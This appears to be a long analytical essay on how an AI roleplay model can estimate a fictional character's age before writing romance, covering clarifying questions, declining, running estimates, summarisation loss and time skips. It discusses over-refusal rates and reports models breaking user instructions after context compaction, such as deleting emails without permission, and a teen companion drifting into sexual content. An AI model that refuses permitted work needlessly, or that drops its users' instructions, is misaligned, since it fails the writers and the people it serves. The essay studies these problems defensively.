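A twelfth-grader whose card says she is 18 is among the hardest cases, even though her stated age doesn't really conflict with her grade. Both 17 and 18 are plausible, so the story offers no way to check the claim. Averaged over the school year, slightly more than half of twelfth-graders are minors. If her label has the 1/20 ratio from the table's first row, the chance that she is a minor falls to about 6%. If it is a blanket label, the chance doesn't fall at all.

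The conflict is also hard to resolve when the model caused it. In Robin's story, the user mentioned homework, but the model invented the note for the teacher. The note is weak evidence of the age the card's author intended, so it should count for less than if the user had written it. But the note is now part of the story, and a reader who starts at that scene will picture a schoolchild. If the author did intend an adult, the card is right about Robin's age, but the scene still reads as one about a schoolchild, and a better estimate of Robin's age won't change that.

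## What the model can do when the age is unclear

In an invented roleplay, Tess works at the front desk of a seaside hotel. She and the night porter, Ilias, who is 31, are looking for a missing guest. Tess's character card doesn't give her age. After thirty turns, the user writes that Ilias has fallen in love with Tess and wants to take her to the harbour dance. Her age hasn't mattered until now, and she could be a 17-year-old with a summer job or a woman of 40.

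The model can respond inside the story, speak to the user out of character, or decline some or all of what comes next. It learns more about Tess from some of these responses than from others, and some are much worse for a writer who always meant her to be an adult.

### Staying inside the story

The mildest response is to continue the scene but keep it free of romance and sexual content. Tess can laugh, say she is on shift until midnight, and go back to the guest register. The user loses very little, and the next few turns may give a clue to Tess's age, such as a mention of her mortgage or her exam results. They may also give no clue, because the user doesn't know that the model needs one.

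This response fails if the model leaves out explicit content but continues the courtship. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions for that model in Anthropic's own apps, which ban "romantic or sexual content involving or directed at minors". Even a chaste romantic scene with Ilias would break that rule if Tess is 17.

The model can also steer the plot elsewhere, for example by having the missing guest's sister call the desk. One such interruption is ordinary storytelling, but the model learns almost nothing from it about the character's age, since most users who planned a dance will return to it whatever age they had in mind. The user can't correct a misunderstanding that nobody has mentioned, and by the third phone call the model will seem to be malfunctioning. If the user comes back to the romance, the model should explain the difficulty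 openly.

### Asking, or saying what it assumes

Asking "How old is Tess?" out of character takes a few seconds and interrupts the writer's immersion a little, but it can give the model the fact it lacks. The wording matters because a user who is asked "Tess is over 18, isn't she?" can tell which answer will let the scene go ahead. Frequent questions are tiresome, and asking about a character who is plainly a grandmother will make the writer doubt that the model is following the story.

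Stating an assumption is less disruptive because the user doesn't have to reply. The model might say that it is writing Tess as a teenager with a summer job and will therefore keep her out of the love story. The user can correct this if it is wrong. Assuming that Tess is an adult is dangerous, because if the model announces this and the user carries on, the model has supplied an age that no author gave her and may later treat it as established.

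*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compared people and language models, found that people seldom asked a question when wording was ambiguous, and that when they did, it was mostly to verify something they had already done. Acting first and checking afterwards works for the colour of the hotel carpet, which the model can change in the next turn, but not for content that would be wrong if Tess were a minor, because the model has already written it by the time the user answers.

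### What a question can settle

Asking about a character's age helps when the age is missing, but very little when the evidence conflicts. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a study of ambiguous factual questions, includes a prompt that tells the model to ask for clarification if the user can resolve the ambiguity by stating what they meant, without having to know the answer to the factual question. Tess's missing age fits that description because her author decides how old she is and may never have mentioned it.

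Even then, the writer's answer is stronger evidence if it comes before anything depends on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance Tess is a minor. If the model asks during the search for the guest, perhaps 10% of writers who had a minor in mind would give an adult age, compared with 95% of those who had an adult in mind. An adult answer then lowers the probability that Tess is a minor to about 3%. If the writer gives an adult age only after an objection, the likelihood ratio of 0.75 used earlier applies, and the probability falls only to about 16%.

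Now suppose that Tess's card gives her age as 21, but she has been worrying about what her form tutor will say when school starts again. If the model asks how old she is, the user will probably repeat the number on the card, whether they have been writing about a schoolgirl or a woman. The answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the form tutor is still evidence that Tess is a schoolgirl.

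Asking about the form tutor would be more informative, but it also shows the user which detail to explain away. The model would do better to ask much earlier and in character. During a quiet night shift, for example, Ilias could ask Tess what she is doing in September. The answer would describe her life, and the user would have no reason to shape it. The model must let the user write Tess's reply, or the answer will contain only what the model invented.

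### How often models ask

Language models have tended to ask clarifying questions too rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones reasonably well, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked the questions themselves, they nearly always answered without asking for clarification. Even the models that asked most often, from the Claude family, included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

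Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat such material as a sign that a question is answerable, and that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful. A roleplay also supplies a lot of context, so it could have a similar effect. A model might write the dance even if it would recognise, when asked, that nobody has stated Tess's age.

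The ten models were old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a factual question is very different from a roleplay scene. Newer models may do better, since *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* found that models built for reasoning asked more often. But models can also ask needlessly. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), they sometimes invent an ambiguity to explain their own uncertainty about a fact, which may confuse the user. In a roleplay, a model that had lost track of the character card might ask for the character's age even though the card gives it as 34.

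Anthropic tells Claude Fable 5.1 to try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, which saves the user time in most cases. When a scene depends on a character's age, the model can do this safely only by writing the part that would be suitable for a character of any age and then asking how old the character is.

### Declining some or all of it

The model can decline only the romance, stating that it won't write a love story for Tess and offering to continue the search or begin a different story. This doesn't depend on Tess's age, so it suits conflicts that asking the user can't settle. A writer who meant Tess to be 35 loses the romance and may be offended. The response also fails if the new story includes the same Tess with a different name or a higher stated age.

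The model should refuse only content that would be unacceptable if Tess were a minor. In another published prompt for Claude, Anthropic says that the model should decline only when helping creates "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and that merely edgy or uncomfortable requests don't qualify. Doubt about Tess's age is no reason to avoid a plot in which the missing guest has drowned and Tess and Ilias quarrel bitterly about it.

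Declining the whole roleplay is appropriate when little of it would be left without the forbidden content, or when the user returns to that content after a clear refusal. But declining is a heavy loss for a writer who has spent weeks on the story, and it gives an innocent writer no chance to clarify the character's age.

A mistaken refusal can also affect the rest of the conversation, because Anthropic wants Claude to approach every later request with "extreme caution" once it has refused something for child-safety reasons. Willison picked out this rule when he compared the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and found the child-safety section greatly expanded. The rule helps guard against someone who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request, but after a mistaken refusal it leaves an innocent writer under suspicion. A model with little evidence that a character is a minor should therefore consider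 asking a question or quietly changing the scene before it refuses.

A service can also send the conversation for review. OpenAI (2025) describes using automated systems and human review to identify and block harmful material. It has also published safety policies, including one on romantic or violent roleplay, that developers can give to a reasoning model to filter content live or analyse it later. Those policies are meant to protect teenage users, so they would need changes to help with a character's age.

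Reviewers who read the whole story could learn more than the model can from a shortened copy. But they may also see only an excerpt, and they will usually decide long after the user expected a reply. The user loses privacy, as *AI Dungeon*'s players did, and could lose the account. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), operators have since October been able to identify their end customers to Anthropic, so that safety enforcement can apply to one customer instead of the operator's whole organisation. This protects the other users, but one person then bears the full effect of a mistake. An unclear age is a poor reason to take that risk, much weaker than repeated attempts to obtain forbidden content.

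### Whether the model may rewrite the character as an adult

Anthropic's instructions weigh against making Tess 25 so that the dance can continue. The change has some appeal, because Tess is invented, her author may not care how old she is, and the user gets the scene without an awkward conversation. But Anthropic tells Claude that if it notices it is mentally reframing a request to make it appropriate, "that reframing is the signal to REFUSE". Anthropic also forbids it to add unstated assumptions that make a request seem safer, although that clause is about content directed at a minor. Neither instruction mentions a character's stated age.

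Once the story has shown Tess as a schoolgirl, giving her a new age changes only her label, whether the model does it or the user edits the character card. The model would also be choosing that age only to make the scene permissible.

Changing the whole character does create a different person. A hotel manager with a divorce, a pension plan and twenty years of memories is not the schoolgirl, even if her name is Tess. But she belongs in a separate story, written about an adult from the start. If the model replaces the schoolgirl halfway through and keeps her looks and her history with Ilias, readers will still see the child in the new version. So the model should make neither change to rescue a scene it would otherwise refuse, and if the story has established that Tess is a minor, it should treat her as one throughout that scene.

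A model could apply Anthropic's rule too broadly by treating every charitable reading as reframing. Taking Sam's "baby" as a pet name for Nell is only a charitable reading, because her lease already supports it. Deciding without evidence that Tess's form tutor must be a university lecturer would be reframing. One check can be whether the model would have read the passage the same way in a scene where the character's age made no difference.

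If nothing has suggested that Tess is a child and her author says she is 34, the author is filling in a missing detail rather than rewriting the character.

### Choosing a response

The table covers scenes where the user has asked for romantic or sexual content that the service allows between adults. In any other scene, the model can normally continue. The choices are a judgement based on the evidence about cues and do not describe any company's system.

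| What the story contains | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A stated adult age and no real conflict | Hana, a short surgeon of 30 | Continue without asking |
| No stated age, but clear signs of a long adult life | A porter with a grown-up son | Continue without asking |
| No stated age and little evidence either way | Tess at the front desk | Leave the romance out and ask; go ahead only if the answer is an adult age that fits the story |
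| Evidence that leaves the character close to 18 | A twelfth-grader, even one whose card says 18 | Decline the romance and continue the rest |
| A stated adult age against a strong sign of childhood | Tess, 21, with a form tutor | Decline the romance without asking her age again |
| A stated age under 18, or very strong evidence of one | A tenth-grader | Decline the romance; continue only with scenes suitable for a child |
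| A scene that portrays a child, whatever the stated age | Wick, the 400-year-old spirit | Decline the scene |
| A return to the same content after a clear refusal | Any of the minors above | Decline altogether; the service may review the conversation |

The twelfth-grader will sometimes be an adult, and her author may reasonably be annoyed if the model declines. Declining is still the table's recommendation because the model can't check her age from the story, and the author loses only one part of it.

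When the age is simply missing, the model could write:

> Quick question before the next scene: how old is Tess? Her card doesn't say, and I'd like to write her properly.

When the evidence conflicts, it could write:

> I'm leaving romance out of Tess's story because I don't write it for characters who may be under 18. I'd be glad to carry on with the search, though. Nobody has checked the boathouse yet.

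Neither reply mentions the user's motives. The doubt in the second reply is about Tess, and the user can respond to something other than the refusal.

The second reply also leaves out the form tutor. Anthropic tells Claude to state the principle when it declines for child-safety reasons, but not to describe which cues it noticed or where the line is, since that would teach people how to reframe a request. Anthropic reported a similar problem in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks. It found that the model's longer refusals sometimes explained too much. One refusal, about coordinated fake social media posts, could have helped the user anticipate how platforms detect them.

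This caution makes things harder for honest writers. A writer whose heroine is a 26-year-old at a strict police college can't clear up a misunderstanding without knowing what it is. Publishing general examples in advance, as suggested earlier for disputed ages, would help such writers without turning each refusal into a list of corrections.

### What the 2026 system cards measure

The card for Claude Opus 5 gives child-safety results for five models. Anthropic tested all five without a system prompt through the API, which operators build on. It also tested four of them with the instructions used on claude.ai, its own chat service. On single harmful requests, every model tested responded harmlessly at least 99.89% of the time in each setting. The other results varied more.

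| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Multi-turn conversations handled appropriately, API | Multi-turn conversations handled appropriately, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.15% | 0.19% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.63% | 1.35% | 88% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.00% | 0.12% | 88% | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.00% | not offered | 89% | not offered |
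| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.44% | 0.38% | 89% | 96% |

For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe an artificial user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well throughout, so a score of 86% means that 14% of the conversations failed, not 14% of the replies. The margins of error on the API are three to five points, too wide to rank the models.

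The difference between the two settings is clearer, at least for Opus 5. Anthropic says that in longer conversations, the model was sometimes too ready to accept a harmless reading of an ambiguous request, mostly when it ran without a system prompt. It advises developers whose users may include minors or bad actors to add safeguards comparable to its own. Roleplay services built on the API write their own instructions, so neither column shows how the model would behave on them. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports multi-turn results about as good as Mythos 5's, and again finds that the claude.ai instructions improved the handling of harmful requests.

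Across all 16 policy areas that Anthropic tests, Opus 5 refused only 0.09% of harmless requests on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. But these were single requests on sensitive subjects, and the card gives no comparable rate for long conversations. A model could score well on this test and still interrupt a romance between two 30-year-olds at turn 200 because one had called the other "kid".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, does not mention characters of unclear age in its account of the child-safety tests. It reports that failures in several subject areas were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or roleplay, so the near-perfect scores on single requests may not carry over to stories. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, including in cases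 where the danger emerges from the wider context. The problem with Tess fits the description of such cases quite well, but OpenAI gives no figures for this claim and does not mention fictional characters.

Another test in the card for Opus 5 checks whether a model can leave a question open. It uses short passages about people who differ in age, race or another attribute, and half of the questions can't be answered from the passage. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 correctly answered "unknown" to all of those. When the passage did contain the answer, the model was right only 81.6% of the time, and it was slightly more likely to say it couldn't determine the answer if the true answer matched a stereotype. A model that did the same in roleplay might call Tess's age unclear after the story had made it plain, and ask a question when it should have declined.

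## Cues that build up over a long roleplay

Tess's age came into question in a single scene, but in a roleplay of several hundred turns the evidence may be spread across details that are each too weak to notice on their own. In an example whose story and figures are invented, Dara works on a canal barge with her aunt. Her character card gives no age, and the probability that she is a minor starts at 1%. Over 160 turns, the user mentions ten things about her, each 1.5 times as common among minors as among adults.

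| Turn | Detail about Dara | Probability of a minor if the cues are independent | Probability of a minor if related cues overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Her aunt tells her to take a coat | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 21 | She asks her aunt before going ashore | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 34 | She is saving up for a bicycle | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 52 | She takes the bus because she can't drive | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 67 | She borrows the bus fare | 7.1% | 3.6% |
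| 80 | She revises for an exam | 10% | 5.3% |
| 103 | She has to be back on board by ten | 15% | 5.6% |
| 119 | A lock-keeper gives her a lift | 21% | 5.9% |
| 140 | She has no credit on her phone | 28% | 6.1% |
| 158 | She complains about a teacher | 37% | 6.4% |

A check that treats each message separately starts from 1% every time, so it reaches only 1.5% on each of the ten messages, which is too low to act on. Multiplying the ten likelihood ratios, each about 1.5, gives about 58, which raises the probability from 1% to 37%.

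That figure is too high, because the ten details come from only four facts. Dara follows her aunt's rules, has little money, doesn't drive and is studying for something. In the last column, the first detail from each fact has a ratio of 1.5 and each later one has a ratio of 1.05. The combined ratio is 6.8, which gives a probability of 6.4%. If all ten details came from one fact, the probability would be only 2.3%.

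A longer story also contains more cues that point to the wrong age by chance. Suppose someone tells a character to take a coat in 30% of chapters about minors and 20% of chapters about adults. A chapter with such a line has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of a minor, and a chapter without one has a ratio of 70/80, or about 0.88. Ten chapters about an adult would typically include the line twice, for a combined ratio of 0.77, which is slight evidence that she is an adult. A model that counted only the two chapters with the line would get 2.25. If it kept ignoring the chapters without the line, it would mistake every adult for a minor in a long enough story.

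### Keeping a running estimate

A running estimate is a record of the evidence about a character's age that the model, or a program beside it, updates as the story goes on. It could work like this:

1. Record each fact with its turn, the character it belongs to and its source, which may be the operator, the card, the user or the model.
2. Compare it with the facts already in the record, and count only what it adds to them.
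3. Update the probability, downwards as well as upwards.
4. Before any scene whose content depends on age, compare the probability with the threshold and act if it is higher.
5. Keep the record when the topic changes, a new chapter begins or the service shortens the conversation.

With a threshold of 10%, which fits someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model would act at turn 80 based on the estimates in the third column. The estimates in the last column never reach the threshold, but this doesn't establish that Dara is an adult. Nobody has stated her age, so the model should still ask before writing a romance for her. A rising estimate is also a good reason to ask early.

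Earlier cues about a character's age are easy to neglect once the plot moves on. If the barge runs aground at turn 90 and the next fifty turns are about repairs, Dara still has to ask her aunt before going ashore. A model that judged her age only from the repair scenes would miss most of the evidence.

Reading all the age cues together can also reveal a change too gradual to notice turn by turn. *TurnFlow* (2026), a test of models in multi-turn tasks, took cases that models consistently failed and put all the user's facts into one prompt. Many of the cases became solvable. In some of the original conversations, the model identified a limit early on but complied as the user's demands grew. Given the same demands all at once, it was more likely to refuse or suggest something feasible. The tasks were not roleplays, but the result supports periodically rereading all the cues about a character's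 age as if for the first time.

### Early guesses that the model never revises

A model may judge at turn 5 that a barge worker is a grown woman and interpret everything afterwards on that assumption. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models recover from early assumptions of this kind. They split 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at the start. Listing the same pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

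The researchers ran each instruction ten times to separate ability from consistency. Scores in a model's best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs grew by 112%. Models often answered too soon, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, while most of the cues about Dara come in the middle.

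Reminders helped only partly. When the simulated user repeated all the earlier information at each turn, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59 to 65, compared with the 93 it scored when given everything at once. Adding the age record to the model's input should therefore help, but the model may still keep its first guess.

Newer models have the same weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when a task was spread over several turns. It fell another 8 points when the user proposed a change and then rejected it, which left the task unchanged. The new errors often contained the rejected content. Two of the models, however, stayed at 85% or higher in every version of the programming tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also reports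 that models lose up to about 30% of their original accuracy when users change their requirements.

In Dara's story, the user might wonder aloud whether she should be at school, then decide that she works in the engine room full time. A model that kept the first idea could later give her a school locker. The record should mark the idea as withdrawn but not delete it, because the timing would matter if the user had dropped the school only after the model objected to a scene.

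Telling a model to trust the latest information would cause the opposite error. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites research in which models abandoned correct early assessments for later suggestions. A birthday mentioned at turn 10 should count just as much at turn 300, allowing for any time that has passed in the story.

### What a shortened conversation leaves out

When a conversation grows too long, many services replace the older turns with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether these summaries preserve a user's standing instructions, and found that on average only 17% survived. In one experiment, a user told a model not to delete emails without permission. The model obeyed in all 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.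 When a separate program copied such instructions and attached them to the summary, more than 90% survived.

Age cues are easy to omit from a summary for a reason similar to the one for instructions. A summary of Dara's story would probably keep the grounding and the missing cargo but leave out the coat and the bus fare. If the service still sends the full character card, the model receives the stated age without the evidence against it. A card that said "adult" would then look more convincing at turn 300 than at turn 100, although nothing in the story had made it more believable.

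Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 project rules into an 88-turn conversation and summarised it three times. On average, 91% of the rules survived the first summary, 62% the second and 46% the third. Some loss was unavoidable because the final summary was only about a thirtieth of the original length. Zahn and Chana also use the study to promote their own storage method. But OpenAI's programming tool Codex shows users a similar warning, that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate" (quoted in *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

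A larger context window, the amount of text a model can receive at once, solves only part of the problem. Zahn and Chana found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could retrieve any of 7,000 facts from its input when asked. In a roleplay, though, nobody asks about a detail such as a coat, so the model has to recognise that it matters. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, found that models lose track of inconspicuous requirements as a conversation continues. An age cue mentioned once in passing is likely to be similarly inconspicuous.

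### Characters who drift from their cards

A character can also change without anyone intending it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined, and their answers became more like those the model would give without a role. The dialogues fitted easily within the models' context windows, so missing text did not cause these changes.

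This drift could make a teenage character sound older as the story goes on. If Dara's card had said she was 15, a polished adult voice at turn 300 would be no reason to think she had grown up. The lines the user writes for her are better evidence.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of slowing such drift. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with symptoms of ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Without reminders, the average symptom rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale of 0 to 54. Repeating the full description slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. A correction written for the specific behaviour that had faded slowed it by 87%, but none of these methods stopped it. For a 15-year-old character who has just driven a van into town, a note about the van would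 probably work better than another copy of her character card.

Reminders given only after drift passed a threshold did no better overall than reminders given on a fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that a trigger can react only after the drift has built up. A service could therefore review its age records at regular intervals as well as when a particular cue appears.

Drift also varies by model and subject. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift across 23 models in long programming sessions, but some changed almost at once and one hardly at all. Summarising the session did not reliably reset them. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models drifted only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but much more in ones about emotional problems or a model's own nature. Both studies measured drift from a model's usual assistant manner, which is different from losing track of a fictional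 character's age. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) notes that roleplay tests usually compare a character with a fixed profile, so they show little about characters who are supposed to develop.

In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models playing characters refused more harmful questions as the dialogue went on. They also refused more harmless ones when the conversation centred on the character, which would mean more false alarms in a long roleplay. But the researchers added standard test questions to the end of each dialogue, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle a request that develops gradually out of the story. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) simulated children talking to models and found that the answers often got worse over several turns. Telling the model the child's age improved the answers but did not slow the decline.

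A more serious change occurred in Good Rudi, a red panda companion that xAI offered to teenagers using Grok. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), based on tests between November 2025 and January 2026, found that in prolonged conversations Good Rudi began replying in the voices of companions meant for adults, with sexual content. The assessment doesn't report how many conversations the testers held or how often this happened. The testers posed as teenagers, so the finding concerns the age of users, not how Grok judges a character's age. It still shows that a short test can miss how a companion behaves later. Forgetting may not fully explain the change, because the testers also found that Grok followed conversations reliably across turns.

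### Details that the model adds itself

A model can treat details it added earlier as evidence of a character's age. Suppose the user writes only that Dara lives with her aunt. The model gives her a bedtime, then a school bag to match the bedtime, then a lock-keeper who calls her "little miss". Each addition is plausible given the one before, but together they make Dara a child when nobody had decided her age. Laban and colleagues describe a similar problem in long answers, where a model may confuse its own assumptions with what the user asked for.

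The record therefore needs a source for every fact. If six of the ten details in the table had come from the model, the user's four details would give a probability of at most 4.9%, even if they were independent. The model's details should be treated as weak evidence of what the user had in mind, unless the user takes them up. For example, if the model mentions Dara's school bag and the user then writes that she left it on the towpath, the bag becomes part of the user's story too.

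Age cues still affect how a scene reads when the model itself added them, so the simplest precaution is for the model to leave them out while a character's age is unclear.

### How long to wait for more evidence

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios as observations arrive and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower limit. If *α* is the acceptable rate of false alarms among adults and *β* the acceptable rate of misses among minors, the limits are approximately

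**upper limit = (1 − *β*) / *α*, lower limit = *β* / (1 − *α*)**

Suppose a service accepts missing 5% of minors and wrongly flagging 1% of adults. The upper limit is then 95, and reaching it takes 12 independent cues with a ratio of 1.5 each. If the service accepts wrongly flagging 10% of adults, the limit falls to 9.5, which takes six such cues.

The lower limit in Wald's test is less useful in roleplay. The test stops when the product of the likelihood ratios falls below that limit, which here would mean concluding that the character is an adult. But the model has to keep checking for new cues, because the story may reveal at turn 300 that she is in tenth grade.

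*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) takes the same view of software that looks for adults grooming children in real chats. It argues that a system should not declare a chat safe while messages are still arriving. In its experiments, the version that raised alarms sooner was also wrong more often. That version was trained with the same reward for every correct alarm, early or late. It scored 0.785 for speed, where 1 means an alarm at the first message, but only 16% of its alarms were correct. A version whose reward depended on timing was slower, at 0.569, but 48% of its alarms were correct. Both caught nearly all the grooming. False alarms were common partly because only 69 of about 11,800 test chats involved grooming. A 1% prior creates the same difficulty in Dara's story.

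*A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) describes a scoring rule that penalises delay in systems that look for signs of depression in people's posts. The penalty is 1 for a miss, 0.129 for a false alarm, and 1 − 1/(1 + *e*^(*k* − *o*)) for a correct detection after *k* posts, where *o* is a deadline. A correct detection at the deadline gets half the penalty of a miss, and one a few posts later gets almost the full penalty. The 0.129 came from the share of depressed people in the data, so it doesn't measure how much harm a false alarm does. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) points out that a strict deadline penalises systems while much of the evidence is still missing, and suggests setting a separate deadline for each person.

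These studies concern real people, so a late alarm may leave a child in danger and a false one may accuse someone innocent. In a roleplay, nobody is at risk while Dara looks for the missing cargo, so the model can wait. It must decide before the first scene that would be wrong if she were a minor, whether that comes at turn 20 or turn 500. It has to act on the evidence it has by then, because continuing the courtship to gather more would not be safe.

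### Scenes the model has already written

At turn 170, the user wants Dara to fall in love with a deckhand. The model asks how old she is, and the user says 22. A student with little money could well be 22, so the model writes the courtship. At turn 230, a letter arrives from Dara's school about her place in tenth grade.

If minors are a quarter as likely as adults to answer "22", that answer lowered the probability that she is a minor from 6.4% to 1.7%. If being in tenth grade is 1,000 times as common among minors as among adults, the letter raises that probability to 94%. These ratios are invented too, but any realistic ones would have a similar effect. The model should stop the romance at once and check for other explanations, such as whether the letter is old or belongs to a cousin.

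If the letter is what it seems, a careful reader who has finished the story will conclude that Dara was a minor back at turn 170. The model's decision may have been reasonable on the evidence it had then, but it still missed that Dara was a minor. None of the developers' rules described so far covers scenes a model has already written, so the steps here are a judgement.

The model should treat Dara as a minor from then on and leave the courtship out, including in memories and jokes. It should also decline to polish, continue or retell the earlier romantic scenes. If any of them were sexual, OpenAI's rule would forbid even a summary or translation. Changing the letter to save the romance would only replace a label. The model could write:

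> I'm dropping Dara's romance, including the earlier scenes, because I don't write romance for characters who may be under 18. We could pick the story up at the lock, where the cargo went missing.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for repairing conversations that finds the earlier steps most likely to be wrong and corrects only those. Here the wrong step is the entry "adult" at turn 170. The courtship depends on that entry, as would an engagement or a jealous rival. The rest of the story can stay, including the grounding, the cargo and the quarrels with her aunt, because it doesn't depend on her being an adult.

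The service can remove the affected scenes from the model's input, although the model can't remove them from the user's screen. This is worth doing because models tend to build on their own earlier text. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* cites a finding that a service can sometimes leave out all of a model's earlier replies without making the conversation worse. In a roleplay those replies contain much of the plot, so it makes more sense to remove only the romance and correct any summary that mentions it.

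Most users in this position have probably forgotten what they said sixty turns ago, so the model doesn't need to accuse them of anything. If the user replies that the letter was a mistake and Dara really is 22, that reply is weak evidence of Dara's age because it came only after the model objected.

A late cue can also show that the model was too cautious. Suppose it declined the romance at turn 170, and the story later established that the exam was for a skipper's licence and that Dara had spent nine years on barges since leaving school. One sentence saying so after a refusal would be weak evidence. If the next several scenes depended on her experience, the model should lower its estimate of the probability that she is a minor, and it could then offer to write the romance.

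## Flashbacks, time skips and characters who change age

Dara had one age throughout her roleplay, but many stories cover years, and a character who is an adult in one scene may be a minor in the next. In this invented passage, Runa is a surveyor:

> Runa, 25, was halfway across the frozen lake with her measuring chain when the ice creaked. It had made the same sound ten years earlier, just before it broke under her brother's sledge. She had lain flat and held out a ski pole until he caught it.
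>
> Three winters later, she came back with a crew of her own.

Most readers will picture Runa as a woman, then as a girl of about 15, then as a woman of about 28. These are her scene ages. A scene age is a character's age when a scene takes place.

A character's age in the scene determines whether the scene is about a minor. Runa's character card may correctly give her age as 25, but she is 15 when the sledge goes through the ice. The model can describe that accident in full. A romance set in the same winter would be about a fifteen-year-old, even though an adult is remembering it. The model would be wrong to treat the adult Runa as a minor because she has just thought about being 15.

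### Following the timeline

Suppose an earlier chapter says that Runa's birthday is in April 1900 and that she crosses the lake in January 1926.

| Scene | How the text places it | Story date | Scene age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the lake | Stated date | January 1926 | 25 |
| The accident | Ten years before the crossing | About January 1916 | 15 |
| The return | Three winters after the crossing | Winter of 1928–29 | 28 |

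The model has to track the birth date and the current story date. For each jump, it must also work out the direction, the length and the starting scene. The starting scene is easy to get wrong here because the sentence just before "Three winters later" is about the accident. Counting from the accident would make Runa 18 when she returns, but 28 is much more likely because she has a crew, and few people lead a survey at 18.

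A dated event, such as an election or a birthday, stops errors in earlier time skips from carrying over, but the date may be much earlier in the text. *ChapterBreak* (2022), a test of models on long stories, gives the example of Billy Pilgrim, the hero of *Slaughterhouse-Five*, who jumps from a wartime scene to 1967. A reader needs details from much earlier in the book to work out his age then.

The age record described for long roleplays can have a separate entry for each period of a character's life, as the Antwerp annotators' labels did. This also works for time travel. If the surveyor meets her younger self, each has her own scene age, and the older one's presence doesn't make the younger one an adult.

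### Jumps that leave a range

Writers often leave the length of a time skip vague. This seldom matters for an adult like Runa, but the same words can make a younger character's age unclear. The table assumes a character is 15 in a scene set in January.

| Words that open the next scene | Scene age | Do the words alone make her an adult? |
|---|---|---|
| "That autumn" | 15 or 16 | No |
| "Three winters later" | 17 to 19, or 16 if the writer counts the current winter | No |
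| "Years later" | 17 or over | No |
| "Ten years later" | 24 to 26 | Yes, if the scene fits |

"Three winters later" probably makes a 15-year-old character 18, but she might still be 17, so the phrase isn't enough to justify content that would be wrong at that age. Other details in the new scene may narrow the range. If her baby cousin is now a doctor, at least twenty years have passed. If she still has the same teacher, the jump was probably short, however the writer described it.

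The model can also ask how much time has passed, preferably before anything depends on the answer. It shouldn't choose a long time skip itself to make a scene permissible, because that would be another way of rewriting the character as an adult, which Anthropic's instructions discourage.

Time can pass in a story without a character aging. A girl who is frozen aboard a spaceship at 15 and wakes sixty years later still has the body and experience of a fifteen-year-old. Subtracting her birth date from the story date correctly gives 75, but that number doesn't measure her maturity.

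Invented calendars cause a similar problem. On a planet with a 200-day year, a character of "18 years" has lived for 3,600 days, or less than ten Earth years. The fan fiction site Archive of Our Own (AO3) applies its warning for underage sexual content to humans under 18 "as measured in Earth years", whatever the fictional setting, according to its *Terms of Service FAQ*.

### How well models follow story time

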